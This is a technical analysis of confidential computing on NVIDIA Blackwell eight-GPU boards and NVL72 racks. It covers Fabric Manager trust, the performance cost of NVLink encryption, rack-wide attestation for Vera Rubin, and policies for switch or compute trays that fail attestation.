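The 510 GB/s rate is about 45 times as fast as the path between the VM and a GPU, which Yin and Wang put at about 11 GB/s for one CUDA context (roughly, one program's session on the GPU). They describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, which overstates it. With NVLink switched off, the GPUs fell back to a network connection at about 10 megabytes a second, which would be too slow for splitting a model across GPUs.

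The B300 results come from single runs during a short loan of the server. Yin and Wang didn't repeat the copy with encryption off, so the 510 GB/s figure doesn't show how much encryption slows the copy. Their isolation test is also fairly weak. It shows that each VM saw the right GPUs under an honest configuration, but they don't report trying to send data from one partition to another or running a deliberately altered Fabric Manager.

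Some platforms don't offer partitions. For Confidential Containers, NVIDIA applies its whole-server rule to Blackwell as well as Hopper. A customer who wants two or four GPUs should ask which platform the operator uses.

### Does it matter that the operator runs Fabric Manager?

Yin and Wang's main concern is that the customer can't verify the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the routing tables it loads into the switches. In their setup, the host controlled all three. They conclude that customers have to trust the host for this part of the machine, but they don't work out what a hostile host could gain from this control.

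Suppose a hospital has four GPUs on a shared board, and the operator changes the routing tables so that the hospital's traffic also reaches GPU 6, which is outside the hospital's partition. GPU 6 receives ciphertext, so the attack fails unless GPU 6 also has the key.

Security therefore depends mainly on which component chooses the GPUs that get the key. If the driver in the hospital's VM gives the key only to the four GPUs it controls, changing the routing tables cannot add a fifth. A malicious version of Fabric Manager might be able to add GPU 6 to the group if it could influence that choice.

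The first design is more likely. NVIDIA instructs customers to install Fabric Manager on the host, which is considered hostile in the threat model, so it would make little sense to let a program there decide who can decrypt the traffic. NVIDIA's claim that the switches are outside the trust boundary also requires the keys to be out of the host's reach. But this is an inference from what NVIDIA intends, and a customer with very sensitive data should ask NVIDIA how the GPUs agree on their keys.

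If the keys are safe, the gap is much less serious, but the operator can still interrupt the job and study traffic patterns, and the customer can't prove that the switches enforce the partition. That missing proof is a problem for a customer whose contract requires a physically separate network, even if nobody can read the data.

### Closing the gap

If a customer rents the whole board, the simplest remedy is to run Fabric Manager in the customer's confidential VM, where the CPU's attestation can cover it, as on Hopper. Nertney writes that Fabric Manager can run on the host, in a separate maintenance VM or in the customer's own VM. Running it in a customer's VM doesn't work on a shared board, because that customer would control the other customers' connections.

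For shared boards, Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a service VM that every customer can attest. Customers could then verify which program was running, but they would also need to know that the host could not change the routing tables some other way afterwards.

Their second suggestion, signing the routing state, could provide that evidence if the switches themselves signed their current tables together with a nonce. A signature from Fabric Manager alone would prove only what it had asked the switches to do. So a full solution probably needs the switches to produce reports again, this time to prove isolation rather than to protect plaintext.

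They also expect something like TDISP to help eventually. TDISP covers a device that one VM controls, so it would need some adaptation for switches that several customers share.

### If one GPU fails to verify

Encryption doesn't protect the customer from a bad GPU inside the group, because that GPU has to decrypt whatever the others send it. If GPU 3 fails attestation on an eight-GPU Blackwell board, the customer should withhold the key from the whole group, just as on Hopper.

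The fallback is better than on Hopper, though. Assuming that the smaller partitions fit inside the larger ones, the bad GPU rules out the partition of eight and one partition of each other size. The other 11 partitions remain usable, so the seven healthy GPUs can still work as a group of four, a pair and a single GPU. A model that needs four GPUs can keep running on the same board, whereas a Hopper customer would have to find another server or give up NVLink.

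The customer has to start a new VM on the new partition, attest its GPUs and load the model again. Loading can take longer than activating the partition. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto one confidential B300 with the default software, and 8.4 seconds with a loader they designed for confidential mode. They also found that Fabric Manager sometimes kept outdated information about partitions, which caused errors in the VM, so an operator should check its state before moving a customer.

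A switch with altered firmware does not cause attestation to fail, because nobody requests a report from it. The customer will notice such a switch only if it disrupts traffic.

### The cost of encryption

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured what Yin and Wang could not. They ran each workload twice on a server with eight B200s, once in a confidential VM with the GPUs in confidential-computing mode and once with both protections off.

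Asad and Grunseid first measured the links between four GPUs. Encryption reduced the speed of direct copies by 11% to 18%, depending on which part of the GPU did the copying. Small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long, 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. For an all-reduce, in which the GPUs add up their partial results and each receives the total, speed fell from 185 GB/s to 156 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid give this loss as 10%, but their figures imply about 16%. They also give a 10% loss for an all-to-all exchange, but their figures imply about 13%.

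A complete workload usually loses less, because the GPUs spend only part of their time exchanging data. If they spend 16% of it on exchanges that now take 19% longer, the whole job takes about 3% longer. The actual losses varied with the workload:

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving on eight GPUs, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 2.8% and 3.6% less throughput in two sessions |
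| The same on four GPUs | 1.5% less |
| Eight GPUs, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 14.4% less |
| Eight GPUs, 32,768 tokens in and 2,048 out | No measurable loss |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers | Each step takes 13% longer |
| The same in 8-bit numbers | Each step takes 24% longer |

The serving results are for MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters. Performance drops most for short answers because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt and comparatively little for each word they generate. With a long answer, the overhead of processing the prompt is spread over more output.

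The first two rows are the most reliable because Asad and Grunseid ran each configuration in them five times per session. The other serving figures come from single runs, which they say can be off by about two percentage points. Single runs of the first row's configuration gave losses of 4.8% in one series and 1.1% in another.

Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so using all eight for this model would be wasteful even without encryption. Asad and Grunseid recommend splitting a model over no more GPUs than it needs and using methods that avoid an all-reduce in the attention part of each layer, where the model relates words to one another. As prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% with attention split over two GPUs, but fell from 11.1% to 1.9% in a setup that didn't split it. The all-reduce is a plausible explanation, but the two setups also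 used different models and different numbers of GPUs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting attention.

NVIDIA reports similar slowdowns on the B300. With Qwen3.5-397B, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 configurations, averaging just under 4%. The blog post's summary of "up to" 98% of normal performance therefore describes the better results. NVIDIA doesn't state how many GPUs ran the model, but at one byte per parameter its weights need about 397 GB, which is more than one B300 holds.

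### Does confidential mode disable multicast?

With multicast, a GPU sends data once and the switch delivers copies to several other GPUs. According to gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, Blackwell's confidential mode disables multicast and makes Qwen3.5-397B 61% slower in SGLang, a popular program for serving models. The article attributes the finding to a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda and presents the slowdown as a permanent result of the hardware design.

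The first half of the claim holds up. Asad and Grunseid also found that confidential mode blocks multicast over NVSwitch, and had to move one operation to a method that doesn't use multicast. They cite NVIDIA's white paper for the restriction, although the paper doesn't discuss multicast. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list multicast functions as unsupported, but for PPCIe on Hopper. PPCIe sends unencrypted data over NVLink, so encryption can't be the only reason for the restriction.

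The 61% figure is a poor guide to how much performance is lost without multicast. NVIDIA tested the same model in SGLang with several software fixes and lost at most 7.5%. Asad and Grunseid lost about 3% on their main serving test, also without multicast in confidential mode. They found that an unmodified SGLang lost 34% to 39% on a single GPU, where NVLink plays no part, because it waited for each small copy from the GPU to the CPU. With a fix for those copies and some other changes, single-GPU losses in a test with another model were mostly around 1%. Much of the reported 61% could easily have the same cause.

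But NVIDIA's test may understate the performance loss for some customers, because the non-confidential baseline ran without SGLang's symmetric-memory option. That option can speed up exchanges between GPUs and may use multicast to do so. Customers who normally turn it on should compare confidential mode with their own fastest configuration.

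## Can a whole NVL72 rack be attested as one unit?

A GB200 or GB300 rack probably can't be attested as one unit. The GPUs and switch trays can sign reports about themselves, but the Grace CPUs apparently can't run confidential VMs, and NVIDIA's documentation describes attesting the switch trays one at a time. The next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, is the first rack that NVIDIA describes as a TEE. NVIDIA has announced a way to attest that rack as one system, but its public descriptions leave out most of the steps.

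### Eighteen computers on one network

A single confidential VM can include every GPU on a Hopper baseboard but not every GPU in an NVL72 rack, because a VM runs on one computer and the rack has 18, one in each compute tray. A model that uses all 72 GPUs therefore needs software on every tray, and the software on one tray can't directly request an attestation report from a GPU in another.

Suppose an AI developer runs a model across the rack, and a GPU in tray 1 sends its results to a GPU in tray 12. The developer needs to know whether the second GPU is genuine and whose software controls tray 12, because that software can copy the results out of the GPU's memory. So 72 valid GPU reports wouldn't be enough, even if every switch were healthy. Someone also has to check the CPUs and software of all 18 trays.

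A verifier outside the rack can check each of the 18 trays once, and a key server can release the model only if all of them pass. This is simpler than having the trays check one another, because each tray would have to check 17 others, for a total of 306 checks, and the developer would still have to collect the results.

On a Blackwell baseboard, one driver can probably decide which GPUs get the NVLink encryption key. No single driver controls all 72 GPUs in a rack, so the trays need another way to agree on which GPUs belong to the group. If the operator can add its own tray to the group, that tray's GPUs can decrypt whatever the others send them. A safe design therefore has to attest each tray before its GPUs get the key.

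### Does the Grace CPU have a TEE?

Arm's counterpart to Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Grace uses Arm cores from the generation that introduced CCA, but it doesn't support CCA, according to a reply to the NVIDIA forum question *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* NVIDIA had fixed Grace's design before Arm finished the CCA specification and didn't want to delay the product.

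The user was asking about an older product that pairs Grace with a Hopper GPU. The GB200 and GB300 racks also use Grace, so the same limit almost certainly applies to them. A hypervisor on a Grace tray could then read the memory of any VM it runs. Even if the GPUs kept their own memory private, the hypervisor could read the customer's data before it reached the GPUs and after it left them.

A reply in another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, seems to contradict this. The GB10 is a small chip that combines an Arm CPU with a Blackwell GPU, and it doesn't support confidential computing. Someone asked whether this applied to all Grace Blackwell chips, including the GB200, and the person answering wrote that the limitation was specific to the GB10. Both replies can be true if the GB200's GPUs have a confidential mode but its CPU can't host a confidential VM. However,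 the second reply is a single line and doesn't specify what the GB200 supports.

The server maker Supermicro goes further in *Secure AI*, a page that presents the GB300 NVL72 as a system for confidential computing, with support for confidential VMs and containers. The page attributes the CPU's part of the protection to Intel TDX or AMD SEV. This makes sense for the HGX B300, the eight-GPU system on the same page, but the page lists 36 Grace CPUs for the GB300 rack, and Grace has neither technology. Supermicro probably applied a description of the eight-GPU server to the rack, so the page is weak evidence that confidential VMs work on the rack.

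In its 2026 blog post on Blackwell, NVIDIA limits multi-GPU support to eight-GPU boards and describes CPU evidence only from AMD and Intel. NVIDIA's list of supported platforms for Confidential Containers also has only AMD and Intel CPUs, and it includes no NVL72 rack of any generation. The list covers only containers, so it doesn't rule out other forms of support.

A rack may not support everything that an eight-GPU server with the same GPUs supports. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that a configuration validated with one form factor or interconnect doesn't automatically cover another, and that support changes quickly.

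### Confidential Bare Metal

NVIDIA added confidential-computing support for Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks on October 21, 2026, and launched a new option called Confidential Bare Metal, according to Jiemian News (界面新闻) in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Google Cloud is extending its support to A4X Max, a machine type built on the GB300 NVL72.

Jiemian News doesn't specify which deployment options work on the Grace Blackwell racks, but bare metal is the obvious candidate. On a bare-metal server, the customer's operating system runs directly on the hardware. Grace's missing feature matters less there because there is no hypervisor to keep out.

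According to NVIDIA's documentation, the trust boundary in this mode excludes the infrastructure owner but includes the tenant's host software and administrators. A confidential VM, by contrast, excludes host software from the trust boundary regardless of who runs it.

Confidential Bare Metal suits an AI lab that rents GB300 racks from a data-centre company, wants to keep the company away from its models, and trusts its own administrators. If a hospital sends patient records to the lab's model, Confidential Bare Metal doesn't protect them from the lab's administrators, who control the operating system and can read its memory.

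Even without a hypervisor, the data-centre company might be able to get into the machine, because it has physical access and may control the management network. It could try to start different software, or alter the firmware that runs before the lab's operating system. Attesting the firmware is especially important in this mode, because altered firmware could undermine everything the lab installs on top of it. Jiemian News lists hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access control as the protections, but doesn't explain how they work on a Grace CPU.

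### Evidence from the switch trays

NVIDIA has documented this kind of evidence for the GB200's switch trays. Each tray has a CPU that runs NVOS, which NVIDIA describes as a Linux-based operating system for these trays. Each tray also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate processor that lets administrators manage the tray over a network.

Several components have a security chip beside them, called an external root of trust, which holds a private key and signs measurements of the component's software. A different security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), signs measurements that the tray's CPU makes as it starts. In documentation last updated in March 2026, NVIDIA lists this evidence for each tray:

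| Component | What the signed evidence covers | Reports per tray |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Its software image | 1 |
| FPGA, a programmable chip | Its configuration | 1 |
| CPU firmware | The UEFI program that starts the CPU | 1 |
| NVSwitch chips | The switch firmware | 2 |
| CPU start-up, through the TPM | NVOS boot loaders and UEFI settings | 1 |

A verifier outside the rack can collect the first five reports through the BMC:

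1. It logs in to the BMC over a dedicated Ethernet port and requests the list of components that can report.
2. For each component, it downloads a chain of certificates that leads to NVIDIA's certificate authority.
3. It sends a nonce and asks for all the component's measurements.
4. The BMC passes the request to the component's security chip, using the SPDM protocol, and collects the signed answer. This takes some time, so the verifier checks a status address until the answer is ready.
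5. The verifier downloads the answer and compares it with NVIDIA's reference measurements.

The reports cover more than the software in use. Each component has two flash stores for its image, and the security chip measures both stores and its own firmware. So an attacker who left altered firmware in the spare store would still change the measurements.

The two NVSwitches in a tray share one set of reference measurements because, according to NVIDIA, they should run the same firmware except briefly during an update. A verifier that checks a tray during an update may therefore find a difference between them that does not indicate tampering.

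The TPM's evidence needs a separate request through NVOS, because the BMC doesn't provide it. NVOS can also supply the other five reports, but the nonce is optional there. If the verifier doesn't send one, the BMC generates it, so a remote verifier should always send its own.

A GB200 rack has nine switch trays, which together can produce 45 component reports and nine TPM reports. One report from each of the 72 GPUs brings the total to 126, not counting any evidence from the CPUs in the compute trays. NVIDIA's instructions cover a single switch tray and don't include a step for combining the reports from all nine.

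### Why firmware evidence doesn't make the rack a TEE

If all 126 reports pass, the customer knows that the chips are genuine and that their measured firmware is approved. A hypervisor on a Grace tray could still read patient records in memory, because approved firmware doesn't stop it. A TEE provides evidence of identity and firmware, and also limits what the operator can do with the machine.

The switch evidence also has gaps. An earlier version of the documentation says NVIDIA supports TPM measurements of the core firmware, drivers and security settings from start-up, and the newer version adds the NVOS boot loaders. Neither version lists the programs that NVOS starts later or the routing tables in the switches. A customer with a full set of valid reports therefore has no proof of which GPUs the switches allow to communicate. Fabric Manager leaves the same gap on Blackwell baseboards.

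The listed measurements also don't identify the GPUs connected to a switch, whereas NVIDIA's claims for a Hopper switch include a field for its neighbours. An operator could forward reports from nine healthy switch trays in another rack, and the listed measurements wouldn't show that the reports came from there.

A lesser problem is that the verifier needs a login for the BMC or NVOS, which the operator of a rented rack may not want to give customers. The operator could instead collect the signed reports and pass them on, as long as the customer chooses the nonce.

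### What does Vera Rubin add?

NVIDIA announced confidential computing for the Vera Rubin version of the rack at the CES trade show in January 2026. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), NVIDIA's Dion Harris calls it the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment" and credits a confidential-computing feature in the new Vera CPU. This fits the evidence about Grace, because the GPUs already had a confidential mode and could encrypt NVLink traffic, so the CPU was the main missing part.

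NVIDIA's current product page describes the rack as one security domain that spans 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* adds that the rack encrypts data on its high-speed connections and provides hardware-level attestation.

Vera also connects to its GPUs through NVLink-C2C, a chip-to-chip version of NVLink, instead of PCIe. NVIDIA claims that the rack runs almost as fast with confidential computing as without encryption, and credits NVLink and NVLink-C2C for this. CRN Asia lists NVLink-C2C at 1.8 TB/s, but that is the link's rated speed, not a measurement in confidential mode.

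A rack with NVIDIA's own CPUs should also be easier to bind together. NVIDIA designs both the Vera CPU and the Rubin GPU, so it could have the CPU sign a statement about which GPUs it connects to, which it can't do on an Intel or AMD server. NVIDIA's product pages don't confirm that Vera does this.

The drawback is that customers have to trust NVIDIA for more of the system. On an x86 server, a second company vouches for the CPU and the confidential VM. In a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA designs the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink switches, and presumably issues all their certificates and reference measurements. A customer who also uses NVIDIA's hosted verifier would have no independent check on any of these chips.

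### How would a verifier attest the rack?

The best public outline is the abstract of Nertney and Gilson's talk in June 2026. It mentions a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing on Vera Rubin, where a node is one of the computers in the rack. One challenge it describes is attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches "as a unified trusted system". The evidence therefore seems to include the switches again, unlike on the B300 baseboard that Yin and Wang examined.

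NVIDIA's device documentation supports this reading. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch chip, which Vera Rubin uses, among the devices that support SPDM attestation. The newer *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists that chip separately from the external security chips that sign for GB200 switches. This suggests that the new switch can sign its own report.

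With these pieces and the procedures for earlier machines, the likely sequence is as follows. Several steps are inferences.

| Step | How well NVIDIA's public material supports it |
|---|---|
| The relying party chooses a nonce | GB200 switch trays accept one, but NVIDIA doesn't say whether a single nonce covers a Vera Rubin rack |
| Software on each compute tray collects reports from its CPUs and GPUs | Likely, because earlier confidential VMs collect their own evidence |
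| Each switch tray's BMC collects reports from its switches | Documented for GB200, and the NVLink 6 switch supports the same protocol |
| A verifier compares every report with reference measurements | Standard on earlier NVIDIA systems |
| The verifier confirms that all the trays belong to one rack | Nertney and Gilson name binding as a challenge, without giving a method in the abstract |
| The verifier combines the results into one verdict | The abstract gives the goal but no format or rule |

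Binding the trays together is the hardest step. A shared nonce wouldn't be enough, because an operator could relay it to a tray in another rack. Signed lists of neighbours, like those in the Hopper claims format, would help if every GPU and switch provided one.

The NVLink encryption keys could tie the attestation reports more strongly to the GPUs actually connected to the customer's network. Suppose the GPUs accept a key only from trays that have passed attestation, and each GPU proves during the exchange that it is the chip that signed the report. Relaying a report from a GPU in another rack would then gain the operator nothing, because the connected GPU wouldn't get the key. A sensible design might work this way, but NVIDIA hasn't confirmed it in these descriptions.

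The rack's evidence could be checked inside or outside the rack. One compute tray could collect and check every tray's evidence and send out a single result, but the relying party would then need proof of the software on that tray, since the result covers all the others. An outside verifier could check every report itself and wouldn't have to trust a lead tray. It would need a rule requiring exactly 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the expected set of switches. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives nine switch trays per rack, as in the GB200.

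A rack could be a unified security domain, with all its internal traffic encrypted, and still give the customer dozens of separate results. Even for a Hopper baseboard, NVIDIA's hosted verifier returns separate results for GPUs and switches. Until NVIDIA publishes a format for the whole rack, a customer should plan to combine the results on its own key server.

### What can customers use today?

NVIDIA lists the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as available now and, on its platform page, describes Vera Rubin as in full production. It's less clear how much of the security design customers can already use.

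| | GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Confidential-computing support, in October 2026 | A TEE across the whole rack, in January 2026 |
| Documented | Signed firmware evidence from each GB200 switch tray | SPDM support in the switch chip, and a general description of the security domain |
| Shipped | The racks, with Google Cloud extending confidential-computing support to its GB300 machines | The rack, which NVIDIA sells with confidential computing as a feature |
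| Tested by outsiders | Apparently no public test of confidential mode | Public speed tests, but apparently none of confidential mode |

Jiemian News lists Grace Blackwell NVL72 and the eight-GPU Rubin systems with x86 CPUs as newly supported, but not Vera Rubin NVL72. The most likely reason is that NVIDIA already counted Vera Rubin NVL72 as supported, since the list covers only additions. The eight-GPU Rubin systems avoid the hardest part of the problem because one server can hold all their GPUs.

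Cloud providers' support is also hard to interpret. Tech Edition names 11 providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and Lambda. A provider could be on that list just for offering confidential VMs with a single Hopper GPU, so the list doesn't show that any of them lets a customer attest a whole Vera Rubin rack.

The rack's benchmark results also don't show whether it is secure. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that Vera Rubin led the MLPerf tests in November. MLPerf Training measures how fast a system trains models to a target accuracy. The results show that the hardware works and is fast, but a rack could achieve the same scores with confidential mode off.

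Outsiders have tested confidential mode much more thoroughly on eight-GPU Blackwell servers than on Vera Rubin racks. In a comparable test of a Vera Rubin rack, they would attest all its trays, run a model across them in confidential mode and try to substitute a tray from another rack. VentureBeat writes that customers can verify such systems cryptographically instead of relying on a cloud company's contract. To do that, customers need a published procedure for the rack and a verifier that rejects the substituted tray.

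For now, a customer should ask the operator for evidence about the exact rack on offer. NVIDIA's hardware requirements include recording each deployment's server model, CPU TEE, GPU model and count, firmware, confidential mode and acceptance tests. For a GB300 rack, the customer should check the CPU TEE entry first, because one that names Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP was copied from a different machine.

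## What happens when one GPU or switch tray in an NVL72 rack fails?

A tray in an NVL72 rack can stop working, or it can work normally but fail attestation. NVIDIA's software detects a tray that has stopped working, and since January 2026 the rack has been able to keep running with one of its nine switch trays missing. The same software may report a tray with altered firmware as healthy. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a procedure for isolating such a tray, so the customer and the operator have to work out their own response.

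### When the hardware stops working

When a GPU in a GB200 rack breaks, the customer's job fails, according to a July 2025 guide to dividing these racks into partitions (NVIDIA, 2025). The control plane, the software that manages the NVLink network, marks the GPU as disconnected, and the administrator can start new jobs on the other 71 GPUs. If a compute tray breaks, 68 GPUs remain. Even one dead link between a GPU and a switch takes that GPU off the network.

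Every GPU connects to both switch chips in every switch tray. According to the guide, the failure of one tray used to cut all 72 GPUs off from NVLink, though they could still run separate jobs. To service a tray, the administrator had to delete every partition in the rack and recreate them afterwards.

That changed with the R580 driver. In its January 2026 release notes, NVIDIA (2026) lists support for running the network with a single switch tray failed or removed, at reduced bandwidth. The notes don't give a figure for the reduction, but the link counts for a GB200 rack imply one:

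1. Each GPU has 18 links, one to each switch chip. A link carries 50 GB/s in each direction, so a GPU can send 900 GB/s and receive 900 GB/s. Together these make up the 1.8 TB/s that NVIDIA (2025) gives in its user guide for the DGX GB200.
2. A switch tray has two chips, so losing one leaves each GPU with 16 links.
3. Sixteen links carry 800 GB/s each way, or 1.6 TB/s in total. The loss is 2/18, about 11%.
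4. Across 72 GPUs, the total falls from 129.6 TB/s to 115.2 TB/s.

Cisco describes the same switch arrangement in the GB300 rack, so the fraction should be the same there. The calculation assumes traffic spreads evenly over the remaining links. Most jobs would slow down by much less than 11%, because GPUs spend only part of their time exchanging data. A job that spends a fifth of its time on bandwidth-limited exchanges would take about 2.5% longer.

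The R580 notes cover the loss of only one tray, and the effect depends on which tray fails. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*, the control plane runs on a "leader" switch tray, typically the first in the rack. The 2025 guide warns that if the control plane restarts on a different tray, it can't restore the partition settings saved on the old one. If that is still true, losing the leader also means rebuilding the partitions.

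Bringing a tray back can also cause a fault. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* reports that NVLS traffic, in which the switches help copy or combine data, fails after a reboot of only some of the switch trays. Once all the trays are back, the administrator has to restart NMX-C, the controller for the NVLink network.

It's also unclear whether a job running when the tray fails will survive. The R580 notes say the GPUs "continue to operate", but the 2025 guide says they need a reset after a switch tray reboots. In confidential mode, a reset destroys a GPU's session keys, so customers should plan to attest the rack again and reload their model.

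### When the tray works but fails attestation

Suppose the firmware on switch tray 3 doesn't match NVIDIA's reference measurements, but all its links are up and traffic flows normally. The control plane then has no fault to respond to. NVIDIA's partition guide covers hardware faults, and its instructions for attesting a switch tray cover collecting and checking the evidence, but neither explains how to isolate a tray that fails the check. NVIDIA's newer release notes from August, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026), list fixes to partition handling but no such procedure.

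For a compute tray, the operator can adapt the procedure for broken hardware. NVIDIA recommends moving a faulty tray into an "Out For Repair" partition, which keeps its GPUs away from the customer's:

1. The administrator creates an empty partition.
2. The administrator removes the tray's GPUs from the customer's partition and adds them to the empty one.
3. Technicians repair or replace the tray.
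4. The administrator moves the GPUs back.

After an attestation failure, the customer should add a step and attest the tray before its GPUs return.

This isolates the tray only on NVLink. NVIDIA warns that partitions don't separate tenants on other networks or in storage. The trays also run IMEX, a service that lets GPUs in different trays map one another's memory. NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* (2025) instructs administrators to give each tray a list of the others' network addresses for this service, so it makes sense to remove the failed tray from that list too.

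If only one GPU in a compute tray fails, it's still safer to exclude all four, because the same operating system controls them all. On GB200, two GPUs attached to one Grace CPU can also share part of its memory through a feature called Extended GPU Memory. NVIDIA warns that this access bypasses the address translation that normally keeps virtual machines apart. If the feature is on and the two GPUs are in different partitions, the bad GPU could reach memory in its neighbour's partition. NVIDIA therefore recommends turning the feature on only where partitions contain whole compute trays.

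A switch tray can't go into a repair partition, because partitions contain GPUs. The operator could instead power off a tray that fails attestation, since the R580 driver tolerates that kind of hardware loss. This is an inference from the release notes, not NVIDIA's advice.

The customer also needs evidence that the tray is off. The GPU driver on each compute tray can report the state of every link. Each GPU should have 16 active links and two dead ones, for a total of 144 dead links across the rack. This evidence comes from software on the compute trays rather than the operator's control plane, so that software must itself pass attestation.

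Counting dead links shows that two switch chips are gone, but not which two. A hostile operator could switch off a healthy tray, leave the bad one running, and relay reports from a healthy tray in another rack to reach the expected number of reports. To rule this out, the customer needs signed evidence of which switch is at the other end of each link.

### Reject, exclude or tolerate?

The customer can choose among four policies. All four require compute trays that can provide a protected environment, which GB200 and GB300 racks probably do only in the bare-metal mode.

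| Policy | What remains protected | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the rack | All the customer's data, because the key server doesn't release the key | All 72 GPUs until the operator fixes the rack |
| Exclude a compute tray and attest the rest | Data on the other 17 trays, if the excluded GPUs don't get the NVLink key | 4 GPUs, or 5.6% of the rack |
| Exclude a switch tray and attest the rest | Data on all 72 GPUs, with every remaining switch verified | About 11% of NVLink bandwidth |
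| Keep an unverified switch tray | The contents of NVLink traffic, if the encryption and its keys are sound | Evidence about the tray's firmware, and any assurance that it will deliver traffic or enforce partitions |

Rejecting the rack is the easiest policy to get right, because the verifier needs only one rule. It suits a customer with a spare rack or very sensitive data. But it makes 72 GPUs unavailable because of a problem that might affect one chip.

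A GB200 partition can contain any set of GPUs in the rack, unlike partitions on Yin and Wang's eight-GPU B300 board, which come in fixed sizes. An administrator who excludes a compute tray can therefore create a partition with the remaining 68 GPUs. The customer may not be able to use all 68, because many ways of splitting a model need a number of GPUs that divides evenly. A customer using one of these methods might run on 64 GPUs and leave four idle.

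The argument for keeping an unverified switch is that encryption protects the data passing through it. In its description of the GB200 rack, NVIDIA says Blackwell's NVLink protection provides both confidentiality and integrity. If so, a switch with altered firmware can't read the customer's data, and the receiving GPU will detect any change to it. The switch can still drop traffic or record its patterns, a risk that customers on eight-GPU Blackwell boards already accept.

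The policy is riskier in the rack, partly because the unverified tray might be the leader. According to NVIDIA, the switch trays' software image includes Fabric Manager and the NVLink Subnet Manager, which calculates and loads the switches' forwarding tables. Someone who controls the leader could therefore change routes throughout the rack. Encryption would still hide the data, but healthy firmware on the other eight trays wouldn't keep the routes correct.

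NVIDIA describes a feature called SHARP, in which the switches also do arithmetic to combine data from several GPUs instead of just forwarding it. A switch can't add numbers it receives only as AES-GCM ciphertext. So either confidential mode turns SHARP off, or the switch must have access to the plaintext and belongs inside the trust boundary. A customer who plans to keep an unverified switch should ask NVIDIA which is true.

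None of this applies to a GPU that fails attestation, because it has to decrypt the data that it works on.

Excluding a switch tray is usually the better choice. It reduces bandwidth by about a ninth, but the customer no longer has to rely on encryption alone. Keeping the tray is easier to defend when the failure has a known, harmless cause, such as new firmware whose reference measurements NVIDIA hasn't published yet. An unexplained failed check is more reason to suspect a switch than the lack of any check.

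### Why a fixed layout conflicts with fault tolerance

An operator sets the expected rack topology in the control plane. NVIDIA's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation* lists `gb200_nvl72r1_c2g4_topology` as one permitted value, meaning 72 GPUs in a single chassis with two CPUs and four GPUs per compute tray. A separate request returns the devices that the control plane has detected.

A partition can keep working when GPUs are missing, so a "healthy" status doesn't show that it is complete. One sample output in NVIDIA's partition guide shows a default partition of 64 GPUs with this status, and a partition keeps the status after someone removes a compute tray.

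An attestation policy that requires exactly 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 18 switch chips will reject a rack with a missing tray as a possible attack, even though the network is designed to keep running without that tray. But if the customer relaxes the policy and accepts whatever reports arrive, the operator can hide a bad tray by withholding its reports while leaving it connected.

The policy therefore has to distinguish a tray that is disconnected from one that is merely silent. A customer could define a few acceptable layouts, each with its own counts:

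| Layout | GPUs | CPUs | Switch chips | Active links per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rack | 72 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| One switch tray out | 72 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| One compute tray out | 68 | 34 | 18 | 18 |
| One of each out | 68 | 34 | 16 | 16 |

The last column reveals a switch tray that is still connected but sends no report. If 16 switch chips send reports but each GPU has 18 active links, two unverified chips are still connected, and the rack should fail attestation.

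These four layouts cover 190 combinations of specific trays, because there are ten possibilities for the switch trays (none missing, or any one of nine) and 19 for the compute trays. A general rule is easier to maintain than a list of all 190. It could require the following:

- Every device that reports was in the rack the last time the full rack passed.
- The missing devices make up whole trays, with no more than one tray of each kind.
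- All links to a missing switch tray are down.
- No GPU from a missing compute tray receives the NVLink key.
- The rack passes a new attestation, with a new nonce, whenever the layout changes.

The customer may struggle to check the rule about the key, because NVIDIA hasn't publicly explained how the GPUs in a rack agree on a key. Until it does, a conservative customer could accept a missing switch tray but not a missing compute tray.

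A smaller layout doesn't make the customer's data less secret, as long as every connected device has passed attestation. An operator could shrink the rack on purpose, but this would only deny service, which the threat model excludes. The customer may still want to set a minimum size, so that a training run doesn't continue for weeks on a badly reduced rack.

When someone replaces a tray, the default partition drops the old GPUs' identifiers and adds the new ones, according to NVIDIA's later R580 release notes. A partition defined by slot position also accepts any GPUs installed in that slot. The network may therefore accept a replacement before the customer has attested it. It's safer for the administrator to create a partition from a list of GPU identifiers, because a new GPU then stays out until someone adds it.

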